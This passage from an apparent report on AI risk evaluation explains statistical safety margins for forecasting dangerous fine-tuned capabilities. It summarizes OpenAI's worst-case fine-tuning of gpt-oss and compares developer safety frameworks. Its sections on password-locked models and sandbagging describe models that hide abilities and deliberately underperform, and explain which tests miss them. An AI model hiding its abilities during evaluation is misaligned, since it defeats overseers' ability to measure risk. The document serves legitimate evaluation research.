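Suppose a developer would consider a model dangerous if it scored 60 or more on some test after fine-tuning. Across models, final scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. A battery with validity r predicts each model's final score, and its errors also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − r²) points. On a bell curve, 1 percent of cases lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the center. To keep the chance of a missed danger at 1 percent, the predicted score must therefore lie below the threshold by at least

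margin = 2.33 × √(1 − r²)

in standard deviations of the final scores.

| Validity | R² | Margin, in standard deviations | Highest acceptable forecast, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 49 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 45 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.40 | 39 |
| 0.66 | 0.43 | 1.76 | 34 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.01 | 30 |

Even a validity of 0.9, which few forecasts of fine-tuned scores have reached, requires a margin of about one standard deviation. With an R² of 0.43, which Kang and colleagues found when predicting scores after RL from scores after SFT, the margin is about 1.8 standard deviations. A developer who accepts a 5 percent chance of error can replace the 2.33 in the formula with 1.64, while one who accepts only 0.1 percent needs 3.09.

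How many models a battery can clear by this rule depends on how close they already are to the threshold:

| Threshold compared with the average final score | Cleared at validity 0.9 | Cleared at R² 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above | 86 percent | 64 percent |
| 1 standard deviation above | 49 percent | 12 percent |
| Equal to the average | 13 percent | 0.4 percent |

When the threshold for danger is far above the scores of ordinary models, even a mediocre battery of tests can clear most models. Among strong models whose average score is near the threshold, a good battery clears one in eight and a mediocre one clears almost none.

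The formula also assumes that forecasters know the true relationship between the battery and the outcome. If they estimated it from 16 models, the margin of 1.0 grows to about 1.3 for a model two standard deviations above the average on the battery. The validity is uncertain too. The best correlation Li and colleagues found, 0.91, has an interval from 0.75 to 0.97, which corresponds to margins from 1.5 down to 0.6.

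Predictions of harm become less accurate still if the predicted outcome is only a proxy for harm, as benchmark scores were in the biology trial with novices. Suppose a battery's predictions correlate at 0.9 with scores on a biology benchmark, and those scores correlate at 0.6 with how much a model helps a novice. If the predictions are related to that help only through the benchmark, their correlation with it is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and the required margin doubles to about 2.0.

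### When dangers are rare

Employers want to know what share of the people they hire will do well, but a test's validity coefficient doesn't give that number directly. In 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables for finding it from three numbers: the test's validity, the share of applicants hired, and the share of all applicants who would do well (the base rate). If half of all applicants would do well and the employer hires the top tenth on a test with a validity of 0.5, 84 percent of those hired will do well.

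The same calculation works for dangerous models, but the base rate may be very low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models would become dangerous after fine-tuning, and a tester flags the 100 with the highest predicted scores.

| | Validity 0.9 | R² 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 9.9 | 7.2 |
| Harmless models flagged | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Dangerous models not flagged | 0.1 | 2.8 |

With either battery, at least nine in ten flagged models are harmless, because only ten models are dangerous. A flag is therefore a reason to test a model further, but only weak evidence that it is dangerous.

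The low base rate also makes the weaker battery look better than it is. Of the 900 models it doesn't flag, 99.7 percent are harmless, but 99 percent of all the models were harmless to begin with, and the battery missed more than a quarter of the dangerous ones. To catch 99 percent of the dangerous models, it would have to flag about half of all models, while the battery with a validity of 0.9 would have to flag only about a tenth. A tester who reports a "1 percent error rate" should therefore specify whether it is the share of cleared models that are dangerous or the share of dangerous models that were cleared.

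A low error rate is also hard to confirm. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of cleared models are dangerous, a researcher would have to fully elicit about 300 cleared models, all independent of one another, and find none dangerous, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Zhang and colleagues had 61 models from six families, which is too few to confirm a 1 percent error rate by counting errors. The forecaster has to rely instead on the far end of the bell curve, where there is the least data.

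### The best of many attempts

Once weights are public, many people can fine-tune them, and one success may be enough to cause harm. Suppose a single training run has a 1 percent chance of reaching the dangerous threshold. If 100 runs vary independently, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. But if the only uncertainty is whether the model learns better than the battery predicted, either every run reaches the threshold or none does, and the chance stays at 1 percent. Real cases fall somewhere in between.

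If the results of different runs follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 run-to-run standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If that standard deviation is 4 points, the best of 100 is about 10 points above the mean. Ten times as many runs would add only about 3 points, so the forecaster needs only a rough estimate of the number of attempts.

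This allowance is added to the margin for forecast error. In the example with a threshold of 60, a developer using a battery that predicts models' average results with a validity of 0.9 needs a margin of 15 points for forecast error and about 10 more for the best of 100 runs. The developer could clear only models with a predicted average of 35 or less.

A bell curve can overestimate or underestimate the best result. If most of the variation comes from occasional failures, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos concluded about their Greek training runs, the best of many runs will be only slightly better than the typical one. Differences between teams can make the best result higher than the curve predicts. The Weibo group scored far higher with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B than the many academic teams before it, and nobody could have predicted that score from the spread of the earlier results.

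### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can avoid the forecast error by fine-tuning the model and measuring the result, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the kind of attacker OpenAI tried to imitate, one who has technical expertise, can collect specialized data and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker can train an existing model much further but can't build a comparable one from scratch.

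The staff trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, and others to perform as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The staff also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

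The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and scored lower on the other three. In four further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

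A released model's score can be badly misleading. On one benchmark of long written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the human experts, who scored about 20 percent. A battery that counted refusals as failures would have recorded no ability, so testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

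The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The staff used contests in which the solver must break into software to find a hidden code. On the professional-level contests, training raised the score by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. In five simulated computer networks, all the models, including o3, scored zero unless they received hints. Supervised fine-tuning and letting the model choose among several actions added at most four points.

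OpenAI's staff give several reasons for the small gain. The released model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so they had no refusals to remove. It had also already been trained extensively as an agent, and most of its remaining failures were general, such as managing time poorly or giving up too early.

They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of the professional-level problems at least once. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to remain undetected on a live system.

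OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of senior staff, reviewed these tests before concluding that the model had not reached the High level. The evidence supports that conclusion for the methods OpenAI tried, but the company acknowledges that it may have underestimated the model. Its training data were fairly small and left out some skills, its scaffolds were simple, and it didn't try more pre-training on the biological texts it had removed from the model's original training data. A comparison with OpenAI's o4-mini suggests that this last omission mattered little. That model was trained on about twice as much biological material, but did no better on biology than gpt-oss once both had the same training against refusals.

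OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. That strengthens OpenAI's claim that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what open models could already do, but it doesn't make the estimate of the model's absolute ability more cautious.

Even this study depended partly on a forecast. OpenAI also tracks a third dangerous capability, a model's ability to speed up AI research. The staff left it out of the study because they judged that gpt-oss was far from the High level and that some extra fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it much closer.

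### Tests on models with a hidden ability

A failed attempt at elicitation may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers used the wrong method. To tell these apart, researchers can hide a known ability in a model and see whether elicitation recovers it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then fine-tuned them without the password. Their main tasks were programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions.

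| What the testers had | How much ability fine-tuning recovered |
|---|---|
| Good examples of long answers | Most of it, often from a single example |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it, from a few hundred examples |
| Examples from a weaker model | Part of it, however many examples they used |
| Only a way to score answers, and a locked model that sometimes succeeded | Most of it, through RL |
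| Only a way to score answers, and a locked model that almost never succeeded | Little or none |

Good examples were often enough to recover a hidden ability, even when they came from only one part of the task. For instance, training on one category of mathematics problems recovered the ability in the others. Training on a subject in which the model had never hidden anything was much less effective. This may be a problem for testers who would rather train on a harmless substitute than on the dangerous task itself.

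The failures matter because people testing for dangerous abilities may also have no expert who can demonstrate the task, especially if the model is better at it than people are. Greenblatt and colleagues apply this concern to Anthropic's 2024 safety tests of Claude 3, which used examples written by an earlier Claude model. In their experiments, a locked model trained on a weaker model's examples performed better than the weaker model, but often far below its own real ability.

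Good human examples may not be enough either. In the Redwood Research essay on elicitation, Clymer argues that models may do best with strategies people wouldn't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training an agent to work like the experts could therefore make it perform worse.

A password is also an unusually simple way to hide an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the models to do the task well when they saw the password, so the skill may have been easier to recover than one a model acquired by accident. In a small experiment, recovery took two to four times as much data when models had learned to hide the ability from the start rather than through later fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that abilities may be even harder to elicit from a model that deliberately underperforms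 during tests.

Hofstätter and colleagues used a method called circuit-breaking to make the ability harder to recover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, explains that circuit-breaking trains both the model's answers and its internal activity to differ when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability both in these models and in ordinary password-locked ones, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

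These experiments show that any battery that relies on prompts can miss capabilities that fine-tuning would bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning a locked model on good examples raised its scores, but putting worked examples in the prompt did not. A few-shot score, one of the better predictors of fine-tuned performance in ordinary models, would therefore have badly underestimated this model. A short training run would have revealed the capability, as long as the testers had good examples of the task.

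### Whom a test team can stand in for

Elicitation by a developer's own staff can set an upper limit on the estimated risk only if other people are unlikely to do better. For particular adversaries, Clymer judges this by comparing labor and skill. If the developer hires 100 people full-time to get dangerous results out of a model, they probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to misuse it, and each is likely to be more skilled. When outside researchers publish a better fine-tuning method, the team can adopt it as easily as a terrorist can, so it stays ahead.

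No team can try every method that future research will produce, so Clymer suggests forecasting how methods will improve and repeating the tests as they do. Repeated testing protects the public only if the developer still controls the model and can add safeguards when a new test gives a worrying result.

OpenAI's gpt-oss test is a good example of this. In August 2025, the company's specialists, using its best training methods, were a reasonable substitute for an attacker with a few million dollars. Their results are much weaker evidence of what someone could do with the same weights and the methods of 2027.

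The margin should therefore grow with the time until the next test. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods raise the achievable score by 12 points a year. A developer who retests every six months then needs 6 extra points, while one who publishes weights and expects people to use them for three years needs 36. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the yearly improvement for dangerous abilities, but a developer who adds no margin for time is assuming it is zero.

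### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires testers to approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of a model. They must use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they should fine-tune the model if the company plans to release its weights. Because elicitation methods keep improving, the framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. A new assessment can be required if the company enables fine-tuning of an existing model or publishes its weights, or if an updated model improves by an unexpectedly large amount.

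Under the framework, every covered model first takes a set of automated tests with predetermined warning scores. If a model scores below these, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached a dangerous level and recommend no further action. The group can also request a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The framework calls for periodic deep dives to check the automated tests, which could show whether the warning scores are low enough.

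Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release. For later versions, the company considers the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, among other things, to decide whether its abilities have changed enough to require another full assessment. It may also run shorter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities to confirm that the model is still below the critical level.

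Google DeepMind's margin is an "alert threshold", set to give a warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company can test more often or change the threshold if progress is too fast for the current margin. Its testers try to use scaffolding and other enhancements that people are likely to add. Under the company's framework, tests should be conservative because outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting abilities than the company puts into testing.

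Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is less specific because the company thinks AI is developing too quickly to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy recommends that developers instead make a strong argument that their models are safe, and Anthropic would like outside bodies to judge those arguments. For models that could help create new biological weapons, the argument should cover attackers who steal the weights and modify them. Such arguments can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, but the policy acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good one.

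OpenAI may be moving in the same direction. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise its framework. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set structured, evidence-based arguments about risk as a long-term goal for large training runs.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI will apply safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Every six months it will decide whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It will do so sooner if it has good reason to think its earlier conclusion no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed a model's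 abilities. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed.

That document also states that a low score on some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of capability, although a high score doesn't prove that a model has reached it. This makes sense if the test measures a skill that an attack requires. For example, a model that can't solve easy security problems won't break into a well-defended network. But a low score rules out the danger only if later fine-tuning can't supply the missing skill, so the test needs a safety margin for what the model could still learn.

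None of these documents gives a formula linking the size of the margin to the accuracy of the test. In practice, OpenAI has treated a model as dangerous when it couldn't rule the danger out. In early August 2026 it was testing Astra, an upcoming model, for the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced that it could not rule this level out and tightened its internal security. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

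The precaution was thus correct in this case, but in mid-August many of the company's internal jobs involving Astra were still on hold until they could meet the new security standard. A wide margin will cause similar delays for some models that turn out to be harmless, which gives developers a reason to want more accurate tests.

### Choosing models to test, or clearing them

A battery is most useful for deciding which models should get full elicitation. In the example with 1,000 models, suppose a regulator can fully elicit only 100. If it picks them at random, they will include one of the ten dangerous models on average. If it uses the mediocre battery to choose, they will include about seven, and with the good battery nearly all ten. Most of the models it elicits will be harmless, but these false alarms only lead to extra testing.

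Even if the regulator means only to prioritize, choosing some models for full testing can amount to clearing the rest. If it does nothing further about the other 900, the mediocre battery leaves about three dangerous models in circulation.

Testing a few of the unflagged models at random wouldn't solve this. If three of the 900 are dangerous, full elicitation of 30 random ones has only about a 10 percent chance of including any of the three. But the regulator could compare the 30 models' predicted and actual scores to estimate the size of the battery's errors, with a standard error of about 13 percent of that size. It could then base the margin on errors measured on the models it is clearing, since these may differ from the errors in the original study.

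Testers could give a short training run to models with forecasts just below the margin. This would take more work than the battery but less than full elicitation. If a model improved much faster than predicted, they would send it on for full elicitation.

Clearing a model using only the test battery is defensible when its predicted score is far below the threshold, even after allowing for forecast error, the best result from many fine-tuning attempts, and better methods. The model should also resemble those used to build the forecast. Many small models would qualify. The case is stronger if someone has already fully elicited a more capable model from the same family and found it below the threshold. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its worst-case study, concentrating on gpt-oss-120b because it was the more capable of the two models the company was about to release. This reasoning can fail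 if the weaker model has had special training in the dangerous subject.

The strongest new models don't meet these conditions. They are the closest to the threshold, so a margin that reflects the forecast's real error would rarely allow them to be judged safe, and they lie outside the range of models the forecast is based on. There are also few of them, so a company that can spend far more on training them can afford full elicitation. Their developers should fine-tune and test them for the most serious dangers even if a battery of tests predicts a safe result.
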